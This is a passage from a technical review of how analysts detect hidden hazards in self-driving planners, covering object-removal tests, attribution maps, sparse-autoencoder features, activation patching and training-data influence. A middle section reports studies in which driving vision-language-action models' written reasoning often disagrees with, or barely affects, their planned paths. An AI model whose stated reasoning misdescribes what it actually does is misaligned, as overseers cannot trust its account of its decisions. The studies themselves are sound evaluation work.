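Guo and colleagues rejected one test of whether hiding the flagged objects makes a planner more stable, because some repairs pass it automatically. The test deletes every object with a plausibility near zero and checks whether the path stays the same. If the repair has already hidden all of these objects, deleting them changes nothing, and the planner gets a perfect score whether or not it had a flaw.

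The researchers designed two alternatives for the artificial scenes. One deletes objects known to be irrelevant from how the scenes were built, not from the plausibility formula. The other inserts a new irrelevant object that was absent when CADET flagged the others, then reruns the whole process. A score of 1 means that the path did not move.

| Repair | Obvious test | Inserted object | Share of objects hidden |
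|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.822 | None |
| Hide every implausible object | 1.000 | 0.993 | 67% |
| Hide the objects CADET flags | 0.983 | 0.969 | 13% |

Hiding every implausible object still gives the most stable path in the fairer test, because it removes two-thirds of the scene. Most of the objects it hides never affected the planner. A stability score therefore means little unless it is accompanied by the share of objects hidden, or by a check that the planner still reacts to real dangers.

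The two alternative tests require knowing which objects are irrelevant, so Guo and colleagues could not use them on real frames. For SparseDrive, they report the obvious test, in which stability rose only from 0.887 to 0.896. They treat this gain as an upper limit on the improvement.

### The car ahead and the red light

A hard rule prevents CADET from flagging any object with a plausibility of 0.6 or more. This avoids false alarms about clearly relevant objects, such as the car ahead, but CADET would also pass a planner that relies on that car instead of the traffic light.

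Suppose planner B is stopped at a red light behind another car. If the analyst removes the car, planner B drives on, so the car has an influence of 1.0. But the car is in the planner's path, so its plausibility is high and the hard rule sets its score to zero. If the planner's list includes traffic lights and the analyst removes the light instead, the path does not change, so the light has no influence and its score is also zero. CADET looks for things that affect the plan when they should not, so it misses planner B's failure to respond to the red light.

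When the car is removed and the light is still red, planner B's new path goes through the junction, so the experiment already exposes the flaw. The score measures only how far the path moved, not whether the new path is safe. An analyst who lists traffic lights as a suspected hazard should therefore look at the new path as well as the score.

Guo and colleagues have another test that could help. They change an object that matters, for instance by making the vehicle ahead brake, and check whether the path responds in the right direction. This test would catch planner B if it were applied to a light that turns red on a clear road. But someone has to choose the light, whereas an automatic score can find cues nobody suspected.

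CADET can also miss a cue spread across many objects, because removing any one of them has little effect. It covers only cues that are objects on the planner's list, so it misses others, such as the car's own speed.

### Attribution maps as a warning of errors

Attribution methods estimate which parts of an image a network's output depends on. They do not need a list of objects, so they can identify cues such as a patch of road surface. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues examine whether the pattern of an attribution map can predict a bad plan.

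They divide the images from six cameras into small regions and search for the ones that matter most. A set of regions scores well if the planner produces nearly the same path when it sees only those regions, and a very different path when it sees everything except them. They then summarise each map with three statistics:

- **Entropy:** −Σ p log p, where p is each pixel's share of the total attribution. A low value means that the path depends on a small part of the six images.
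- **Spatial variance:** how widely the attribution spreads within each camera's image.
- **Gini coefficient:** how unequally the attribution divides between the cameras.

Yang and colleagues expected plans that depended on little visual evidence to be riskier. They tested three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on recordings from 150 scenes. Together, the three statistics had a rank correlation of about 0.30 with the distance between the planned and recorded paths. For predicted collisions, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was about 0.77, so a randomly chosen plan with a collision would get a higher risk score than a randomly chosen plan without one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

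A crowded scene might produce both an unusual attribution map and a bad plan. To check this, Yang and colleagues made the same predictions from the number and arrangement of visible objects and got an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.64. The attribution statistics worked about as well on scenes left out of the fitting as on those used for it.

As a warning system, the method would miss many of the worst plans. When Yang and colleagues selected the 10% of plans with the highest predicted risk, they found 40% to 42% of the worst 10%, which is four times what chance would give. Calculating one map took from about 3 minutes for GenAD to 21 minutes for UniAD, so the method is currently useful only for analysing recordings.

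The statistics also do not identify wrong cues. When a pedestrian steps into the road, even a good planner's path should depend heavily on a small part of one image. At a green light with a stopped car ahead, planners A and B would both depend on the car, and their maps could look the same. A high risk score gives an analyst a reason to examine a plan more closely, but the analyst still has to find out what is wrong.

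### Does the plan depend on the stated reasoning?

Vision-language-action models often write out their reasoning before they output a path, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk". If the path depended on this text, an analyst could read it to find out which cues the model uses. But confounding is possible here too:

stated reasoning ← camera images → planned path

The model could produce both the sentence about the pedestrian and the slower path from the images, without the sentence affecting the path. The text and the path would then usually agree, even though the text wouldn't show how the model chose the path.

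Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define faithful reasoning by intervention. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" in the text, a faithful model's path must turn right, and the images must not be able to restore the original plan by bypassing the text. Consistent text is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it.

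*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared driving models trained with and without written reasoning, images, and other information supplied as text. Planning could stay strong without the reasoning or the images, but got worse without the other text. The study proposed that the reasoning was a by-product of planning. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) object in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that comparing separately trained models does not show whether a given model uses its text.

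Manalu and colleagues instead edited the reasoning of four finished models while keeping the images the same. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless characters, or changed the decision in it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Any edit might disturb a model slightly, so they also reworded the text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of that. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average movement of the path in metres:

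| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

(ORION's figures come from a different dataset. Its negative value means that changing the decision moved the path less than harmless rewording did.)

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to the presence of normal text than to its content. Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the content, but even a changed decision moves its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras does.

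A weak response to the false text makes the text less useful as an explanation, but it isn't necessarily bad for driving. The text contradicts what the cameras show, and a model that followed it completely could drive into a truck because of one wrong sentence.

### When the text and the path agree

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited text with their paths. AutoVLA's path matched the direction given in its text in 187 of 202 scenes (93%), but Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 (46%).

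AutoVLA's text therefore describes its path well, but changing the decision in the text has little effect on the path, as would happen if a common cause produced both. With Alpamayo-1.5, changing the decision affects the path more, but the text matches the path less well. The measurement may partly explain this weaker match. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the path ended on, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction.

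In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), Wagner, Taş and colleagues tested ten models, some built for driving and some general-purpose, on a dataset of 1,000 unusual situations, such as accidents and roadworks. At least one action the model stated differed from its planned path in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. This measure is strict because the path has to match every steering and acceleration action in the model's text.

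Wagner and colleagues then removed the reasoning from four driving models and scored the plans from 0 to 10. Scores rose from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5, from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2 and from 3.13 to 3.30 for AutoVLA, but fell from 3.91 to 3.85 for OneVL. Even when they made the two Alpamayo models generate nonsense as reasoning, the models' paths remained largely sensible.

For eight of the ten planners, average scores improved when a simple vehicle model carried out the actions stated in the planner's text instead of following the planner's own path. Only the two Alpamayo models, the best planners in the test, produced paths that were better than their text. Sound reasoning in the text is therefore poor evidence that the path is safe.

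### Correcting the text on hard drives

The strongest evidence that a model's stated reasoning can affect its planned path comes from *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its reasoning referred to the green light for traffic going straight, and its planned path continued through the turn. When Karnik and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a correct description of the arrow, the model planned to slow to a stop.

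A second model, trained to predict whether a piece of reasoning would be wrong, steered Alpamayo 1.5 towards better wording. The share of correct reasoning, as judged by another AI model, rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult closed-loop drives, the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67%. Across all 888 drives, it fell only from 16.22% to 15.32%, which was not statistically significant.

This is compatible with Alpamayo 1.5 planning about as well without its reasoning. If the reasoning text helps in some scenes and misleads the model in others, removing it could leave the average score unchanged, while correcting it would still help. This also fits Manalu and colleagues' result that the model responds to changes in content.

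It is less clear that more accurate reasoning caused the drop in collisions. Karnik and colleagues also tried generating four pieces of reasoning and choosing the best. Accuracy rose to 85.9%, but the collision rate on the difficult drives stayed at 15.33%. Steering the wording raised the number of statements about braking from 2,701 to 6,066, and the car exceeded the recorded driver's speed by less. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from more frequent braking.

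The effect also depends on the model. When Karnik and colleagues applied the same method to a robot-arm model, the accuracy of its statements about what it was holding rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate barely changed, from 78.86% to 78.26%.

### Changing the scene in front of a reasoning model

Editing a model's reasoning text shows whether its planned path depends on that text. An analyst has to change the scene to find out whether the text or the path depends on the right object. Manalu and colleagues digitally removed the object given as the reason in a model's text, along with the object's shadow and reflections. The models' new text no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always match the text.

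In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), Oh and Lee removed objects from videos of accidents, just before the collision. They tested five small vision-language models, with and without training in counterfactual reasoning (working out whether an accident would still have happened without its cause). People mostly changed their decision only when the cause of the accident was removed. Most of the models did not make this distinction. Without the extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 45.7% of cases, whether the removed object was the cause or irrelevant. With the training, it did so in 52.4% of cases when the cause was removed and 54.6% when an irrelevant object was removed.

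The training did make the models more cautious. In videos without an accident, the same model chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% before training. In an evaluation that rewarded braking in dangerous scenes, this caution could look like a better understanding of danger.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) labels the right cues in advance. An object is "active" if removing it over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is "dormant" if it has no effect now but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian at the kerb, and a "distractor" if neither applies. A traffic light can be active, so the labels cover a cause that CADET's score would miss if the planner ignored it. The labels take more work to produce because people check an AI model's draft for every scene. These reviewers corrected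 46% of the usable drafts.

Chembu and colleagues used these labels to ask 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across the models, a model's accuracy on the questions had no statistical relationship with the accuracy of its planned paths. When the researchers asked for a path under the changed conditions, most models either overreacted or planned almost the same path as before.

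## Reading the features inside a driving model

Changing a scene shows what a planner responds to, but the analyst has to choose what to change. Looking at the planner's internal values may reveal a cue that nobody suspected. The raw values are hard to interpret, so researchers first rewrite them as features and then alter the features to see what they affect.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

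Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers, called activations, one from each neuron. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so an analyst can't simply label neurons one by one as "red light" or "pedestrian".

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

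x = Σ_j a_j f_j

where x is the list of activations, f_j is the direction of feature j, and a_j is how strongly that feature is present. Most of the a_j are zero at any moment.

For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three features:

- red light: (1, 0)
- car ahead: (−0.5, 0.87)
- wet road: (−0.5, −0.87)

A value of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean a car or a wet road. Together, the two neurons identify which feature is present, as long as there is only one. If all three features are present, their values add up to zero in both neurons, just as if none were present. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

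### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the activations. It has two steps:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations x into feature strengths z, and σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as x̂, by adding up one learned direction (a column of W_dec) for each active feature. Training minimises

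‖x − x̂‖² + α L(z)

where L(z) is a penalty for using too many features and α sets its weight. A common variant, TopK, limits the number directly by keeping only the k largest strengths. The driving model itself does not change during this training.

This procedure uses no labels such as "car" or "traffic light", so people have to name the features afterwards. They usually do this by looking at the scenes where a feature is strongest and at heat maps of the image regions that contribute to it.

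Autoencoders for language models often have 32 or more features for each neuron, but the two main studies of driving planners used far fewer. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, used 384 features for 384 neurons, with 24 active at a time. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, looked for a layer with about 256 neurons and used 256 features, with 64 active at a time. They feared that a larger autoencoder would memorise individual scenes, because their driving data contains many frames of the same places. An autoencoder with no more features than neurons cannot separately represent the extra features that superposition is thought to hide, so some of its features may still be mixtures.

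### Activation patching and a cheaper estimate

A readable feature may have no effect on the plan. Researchers test for an effect with activation patching, which is an intervention on an internal value. As *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the method, the analyst runs the model on a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one that differs in a single respect, such as a red light edited to green. The analyst then repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied from the clean run:

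effect = M(a ← a_clean) − M(a_corrupt)

M is a measure of the output, such as the planned speed. If copying one layer's activation from the red-light run into the green-light run makes the car stop, the model uses that activation's information about the light. The drawback is that every layer and position needs its own run.

Motzkus and Bernhard use a variant without a second input. They replace the strength of feature i with its average over the dataset, z̄_i, and measure how far an output f_h moves:

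effect of i on h = average of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with z_i ← z̄_i)|

To save time, they first estimate the effects with attribution patching, which uses the slope of the output:

estimate = (∂f_h / ∂z_i) × (z_i − z̄_i)

One backward pass gives the slopes for all features. The estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes that the slope is constant between z_i and its average. Suppose an output is max(0, 1 − z), where z is the strength of a red-light feature. If z is 3 and its average is 0.5, the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. But setting z to 0.5 would raise the output from 0 to 0.5.

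Motzkus and Bernhard run the exact test only on the features with the highest estimates, so they would never test a feature like this one. Their autoencoder sits just before the model's outputs, so each exact test reruns only the last part of the model, and they could probably test all 256 features this way.

The shortcut is riskier when an analyst traces effects from one autoencoder to another in a later layer. Li (2026) studied this in small language models with TopK autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. The usual estimate assumes that the set of active features in the next layer stays the same, but switching off one feature changed that set in 74% to 89% of cases. In one pair of autoencoders, the estimate's typical error was 74% of the true change. Recomputing the effects exactly was also faster than estimating them for the number of tests an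 analyst would normally run at one position.

### A car ahead and the traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard applied these methods to GTRS, a trajectory-scoring planner that builds on Hydra-MDP. GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each part of a trajectory's score, including collisions, progress, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. They grouped features that tend to be active together. The features in one group responded to a vehicle ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

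Motzkus and Bernhard expected these features to affect the collision heads, but the features influenced every head. Feature 58, for example, influenced the traffic-light head. They attribute this to a correlation in the training data, since a close vehicle ahead often means that the car is near a junction or a light. This real trained model has the same kind of reliance as planner B in the thought experiment. CADET would not have flagged the reliance, because it exempts plainly relevant objects such as the car ahead.

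As a check, they repeated the analysis for paths that would probably hit the vehicle ahead. The same features then influenced the collision heads much more strongly, as they should.

The experiment shows that the feature affects the traffic-light score, but not that GTRS would run a red light. Human drivers also use the cars around them as evidence about a light, for instance when a truck hides it. This becomes dangerous when a model relies on the car ahead instead of the light. GTRS scored 0.9987 out of 1 for traffic-light compliance in the same study, so either the reliance is weak or the test scenes rarely put the car first in line at a red light. Motzkus and Bernhard did not test GTRS in that situation. Their measure uses absolute values, so it gives the size of the feature's influence but not its direction.

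The label "car ahead" for feature 58 is uncertain too. The influences were calculated on the ten scenes where each feature was strongest. If most of those scenes showed cars queuing at a junction, feature 58 might represent the queue and not just the car. Its influence on the traffic-light score would then be less surprising.

### Scores for the absence of a violation

Another reason the traffic-light head is hard to interpret is that it gives its highest score whenever a path breaks no traffic-light rule, which includes every scene without a traffic light. A high score can therefore mean that the planner detected a green light or detected nothing relevant. The heads for staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision work the same way.

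Attribution methods work best when a strong activation has a visible cause, and here it may not have one. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend examining the scenes with the lowest scores instead. They also suggest training future heads to detect violations, then reversing the sign of the output. The final score could stay the same, but a high output from the head would correspond to something in the scene, such as a red light.

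### A rear camera with no effect

Motzkus and Bernhard also examined iPad, a planner that repeatedly refines a small set of candidate paths. Removing the rear camera's image changed no feature activations. They also found no measurable gradient of the planner's output with respect to that image, so small changes in it would not affect the plan. iPad apparently learned to drive without using the rear camera.

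This could be an internal hazard, because a car that changes lanes without using its rear view might pull out in front of a faster vehicle, although the side cameras may cover part of that view. Motzkus and Bernhard did not test this situation. They suggest leaving the camera out or changing the training so that the planner has to use it, but only the second could fix a blind spot. They think other models trained on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, may have the same problem.

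NAVSIM's scoring could be part of the reason. It counts a collision as the planner's fault mainly when the car hits something stationary or in front of it, or has a side collision while straddling lanes. Optimising a planner for this score would therefore do little to make it track traffic approaching from behind.

An analyst could have found the unused camera without an autoencoder by blanking each camera and comparing the planned paths, which is one of the easiest tests that can reveal a flaw this large.

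### Silencing three features in GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero and scored the planner on NAVSIM again:

| Measure (higher is better) | Autoencoder unedited | Three features silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
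| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Part of the gain only offsets the drop in score caused by the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the activations. GTRS scored 0.524 without an autoencoder, so the improvement over the original planner is 0.069 rather than 0.096.

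Even this smaller gain is hard to attribute to the three features. Motzkus and Bernhard also tried TopK autoencoders of other sizes, and with no features silenced, the overall score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552. One autoencoder therefore improved on the original planner by 0.028 through its reconstruction errors alone. They do not report silencing three random features for comparison, which would show how unusual the result is. They also do not report using separate scenes to choose the features and to score them. If they used the same scenes for both, the gain may be smaller on new roads.

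The edited planner also makes 16% less progress. Motzkus and Bernhard say it is more conservative and replaces fast, risky paths with moderate ones that keep to the lane. A planner could improve several of these scores just by driving more slowly. To rule out that explanation, they would need to compare the edited planner with the original set to prefer slower paths.

They do not say what features 177, 59 and 71 represent. The edit may have removed an internal hazard, but developers cannot tell from it which one, or in which situations the planner depended on the silenced features. The edit also left feature 58 in place, so it did not repair the link between the car ahead and the traffic-light score.

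### Route, speed and image in SMTS

Gagvani and colleagues built a planner, the Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer (SMTS). It receives one front-camera image, the car's motion over the last four seconds, and a route instruction (straight, left or right). It generates 50 five-second paths and selects the one with the best predicted score.

Grouping features that were active in the same scenes produced four large groups, which matched slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy.

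The route instruction is one of the planner's inputs, and so is the car's speed, which separates the two straight groups. The result therefore shows only that the autoencoder preserves information the planner was given. That is a useful check on the method, but it does not show that the planner had learned anything about the road. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. For these to average 98.3%, between 78% and 89% of the scenes must have been straight, so always guessing "straight" would be correct for that share of scenes.

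A better test is how much the features depend on the image. Gagvani and colleagues combined each of 9,000 images with all three route instructions and two motion histories, one stationary and one moving steadily. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with route or past motion | 18.5% |
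| Route alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route and past motion together | 16.9% |

About two-thirds of the variation is unrelated to the image. This doesn't prove that SMTS ignores the road, since a small change in the right feature could stop the car. The shares also depend on the experiment, which included unnatural combinations such as a left-turn instruction on a road with no left turn. But de Haan and colleagues showed that planners that receive their own past motion can learn to repeat it, so the result would justify testing SMTS for this flaw.

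### Edited images and steering in SMTS

To find features that respond to particular objects, Gagvani and colleagues edited the camera image while keeping the route and past motion fixed. They used one AI model to propose a suitable edit for each scene and another to make it. They obtained 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes, including 193 with a green light turned red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. In one example, turning the light red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path went from driving on to a full stop.

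Some edits went wrong. In one, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place and deleted several parked cars, so nobody could tell which change affected the planner. Gagvani and colleagues also count clearly visible edits as failures of their method when they barely changed the planned path. In one of these, a clear stop sign appeared and the path became only slightly shorter. Such a case may be the most valuable result for an analyst looking for internal hazards, because the planner might be ignoring the sign.

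They then strengthened one feature at a time, a method called steering, and measured how the path changed. Feature 137 had the clearest effect on braking. Strengthening it raised braking by 0.7 standard deviations, and the effect had the same direction in all 64 scenes tested. The feature was already strongest in these scenes, so its effect could differ in others.

If a feature represents a reason to stop, it should become stronger when a red light appears, and strengthening it should make the car brake. Gagvani and colleagues compared these two effects for the features that responded most to added stop signs, added pedestrians and lights turned red. The directions of the two effects agreed in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between them was 0.17, so a feature's response to the image explains only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. An analyst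 who finds a feature that responds to red lights still has to test how it affects the path.

Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to correct the planner's scoring of its own proposals. This reduced the average distance from the recorded path by 3.44%, or about 5 cm. The same correction with the raw activations reduced it by 2.74%, so the autoencoder itself accounts for about 1 cm of the reduction. They acknowledge that all of these tests were open-loop.

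### Driving world models

A driving world model learns to predict both how a scene will develop and what the car should do. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined three of these models: DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM. They used blocks of up to four directions instead of single directions. A block can represent a property with several dimensions, such as a position. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering*, Swann, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used similar blocks to steer robot models predictably.

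Because the features had no labels, Tao and colleagues labelled 300 driving images, mostly with automatic tools, and found the block that best located each type of object. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average F1 score was 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars and only 0.05 for traffic lights. All the active features together did better, distinguishing red lights from green with a balanced accuracy of 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Traffic lights are small in the image, and a model may spread information about them over many features. An analyst searching these models for a single "red light" feature would probably not find one.

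Their comparison of methods also shows that reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to how meaningful the features are. One type of autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately than another but matched the labels better.

They then tried to prevent 16 simulated crashes, eight in SimWAM and eight in a version of DriveLaW. For each crash, they used the labels to shortlist blocks related to cars or roads, searched for an edit that avoided the crash, and reran that edit with different random noise. Eleven edits removed the at-fault collision in all three runs, but only six of those also passed every other driving check in all three. These checks included staying on the road and braking comfortably.

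In one case, strengthening a direction within a car-related block slowed SimWAM's approach to a truck. Three random directions in the same block did not prevent the crash, so the choice of direction mattered. But Tao and colleagues had fitted the direction to make the car slow down, and the edit was about ten times as large as the original activations. The result shows that a large enough edit to the block can control the car's speed, but it is weaker evidence that an underactive block caused the crash.

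They also report success on the same scenes they used to search for the edits, which they describe as a limitation. Each test followed a single four-second plan, and the other vehicles kept to their recorded paths whatever the car did. The GTRS results come from the same kind of benchmark, although Motzkus and Bernhard describe the improved behaviour as closed-loop. In real driving, slowing for a truck could cause the vehicle behind to brake or change lanes, and the planner would have to respond.

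### Features that change between training runs

An autoencoder starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of a language model. Runs with different starting weights shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders, the type used in the GTRS and SMTS studies, were more sensitive to the starting weights than an older type.

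The result depends on the model and the autoencoder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 smaller TopK autoencoders on another language model and found that a feature had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Switching off the unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activations in each run, so the autoencoders were dividing up the same information in different ways.

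This is more reassuring about average behaviour than about hazards. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and a feature for a rare danger would also rarely be active. Such a feature could have little effect on an average score and still determine whether the car stops for a person in a wheelchair.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar weakness with artificial data, where they knew the true features. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four mostly found the features that were active most often and missed the rare ones.

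They also froze parts of some autoencoders at random values and tested them on language models. The frozen versions' features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked equally well when used to edit the model. A plausible label and a successful edit are therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder found the model's own features.

It is unclear how far these results apply to driving models, where autoencoders are smaller and the inputs are images. Gagvani and colleagues trained their autoencoders from a single random start. A simple check for GTRS would be to train several autoencoders and see whether they all contain a car-ahead feature that affects the traffic-light score. If they all do, the link is probably a property of the planner and not of one particular autoencoder.

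### Choosing which layer to inspect

An analyst can also miss an influence by measuring at the wrong point in the model. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed about 3,000 objects, one at a time, from images of 210 driving scenes and gave the edited images to Alpamayo 1, a predecessor of Alpamayo 1.5. They measured the change at the point where the language model passes information to the part that generates the path. In about 17% of cases, the path changed substantially even though almost nothing changed at that point. They conclude that some influence bypasses it.

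The 17% is a rough figure, and some of the apparent bypass may be noise. Panda and colleagues sorted the cases by whether each change was above or below the median, so 25% of cases would fall in this group even if the two measures were unrelated. Alpamayo 1 also generates its paths partly at random, and only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank of influence across three runs.

The GTRS and SMTS studies reduce this risk by inspecting a layer that the relevant information must pass through before the planner scores its paths. Activation patching can help find such a layer in larger models. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) used this method and found that the part of a robot model that generates movements depends on a narrow band of middle and late layers. Limiting that part to 3 of 36 layers left the robot's success rate about the same.

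A late layer also has a disadvantage. If an earlier layer has already merged the red light and the stopped car into a general reason to stop, an analyst can't separate them in the late layer.

### Hazards this method can and cannot find

Feature analysis is best suited to finding a cue that the model has learned but connected to the wrong output, as GTRS did with the car ahead and its traffic-light score. It can also show that a model barely uses an input, such as the rear camera in iPad. Either finding gives the analyst a specific suspicion to test on the road or in a simulator, but confirming it as the cause of a hazard takes further evidence.

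The method is much weaker for flaws that depend on rare situations. The autoencoder learns from recorded scenes, and people use such scenes to name its features. If no recording shows an overturned truck, no feature will be named for one, although some feature may respond to one. The analysis also cannot show how small errors add up while the model is driving, unless someone runs the model in closed loop.

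The hardest case is a feature the model never learned. If planner B does not represent the colour of traffic lights, an autoencoder has nothing to find. But failing to find a red-light feature doesn't prove that the planner lacks this information, because the autoencoder may have failed to isolate it or spread it over many features. The analyst could train a small classifier to predict the colour of the light from the raw activations. If it succeeds, the information is there, though the planner may not use it. If it fails, the information may be absent or in a form the classifier can't decode. Giving the planner a red light on an empty road would be a more direct test.

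## Tracing a hazard to the training data

Suppose a test on an empty road shows that a planner ignores red lights. The cause may well be in the training data, but the repair depends on what is wrong with the data. If the recordings contain too few red lights, adding more would help. If annotators marked many red lights as green, developers would have to correct the labels first.

### Five kinds of data defect

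| Defect | Example | Likely trace in the planner's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Missing situation | No recording shows the car first in line at a red light | The response is arbitrary and may change when developers retrain the planner |
| Too few rare cases | Millions of scenes include three overturned trucks | The planner copes with those three but fails on slight variations |
| Wrong labels | Annotators left small debris unmarked | The planner makes the same mistake every time and scores well on test data with the same labels |
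| Unsafe demonstrations | Drivers followed the car ahead too closely | The planner copies the drivers accurately, so its imitation error is low where it is most dangerous |
| Duplicated or unbalanced scenes | Drivers overtook cyclists far more often than they waited behind them | The planner uses the common response where only the rare one is safe |

These traces are only clues, since an overly simple network could also make the same mistake every time. A false cue that holds throughout the data, like the stopped car at every red light, belongs in the first row because the data lacks a recording that would separate the cue from the cause.

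Rare cases get little weight because training minimises the average error. If a situation makes up one scene in 10,000 and all scenes start with the same error, halving the error in that situation lowers the average by only 0.005%. Even ordinary manoeuvres can be scarce. To build a dataset for predicting traffic, *Argoverse* (2019) searched 1,006 hours of driving for interesting moments and gave extra weight to turns and lane changes because they were rare. Collecting more of everything is inefficient. According to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), large amounts of low-value data bring rapidly diminishing returns, and the value of a scene changes as the model learns.

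Wrong labels can also mislead the analyst, because a labelling error in the test data looks like an error by the model. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021) examined models that predicted off-road paths in fewer than 1% of recorded scenes. Most of those failures came from mistakes in the map. Checking a failed scene's labels first can therefore prevent a needless search of the training data.

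Duplicating training scenes adds little. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) enlarged the training set of the planner UniAD by duplicating random scenes. The resulting collision rate was 0.35%, compared with 0.31% for the original planner. Random copying leaves the mix of scenes roughly unchanged, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of unbalanced data. The best evidence on that comes from robots.

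### What if this example had not been there?

The direct way to find out whether a recording contributed to a hazard is to remove it from the training data, retrain the planner and see what changes. With 100,000 recordings and one day per training run, testing each recording would take 274 years. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a recording without retraining. *Under the Influence* (2026) traces them to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, which Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017.

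A model with a single weight θ is enough to show how they work. It predicts a car's stopping distance from five recorded distances: 10, 10, 10, 10 and 30 metres.

1. Training minimises the average loss L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ_i(θ), where n is the number of examples and ℓ_i(θ) = ½(θ − x_i)² is the loss for recorded distance x_i. The minimum is at the mean, 14 metres, where the slope of L is zero.
2. Now give example i a little extra weight ε. Training minimises L(θ) + εℓ_i(θ) instead, and at the new minimum L′(θ) + εℓ_i′(θ) = 0.
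3. Close to the old minimum, the slope L′ is approximately H × Δθ, where H is the curvature of L (its second derivative) and Δθ is the change in the weight. Substituting this gives Δθ ≈ −ε ℓ_i′(θ) / H.
4. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n. The estimated change is Δθ ≈ ℓ_i′(θ) / (nH).

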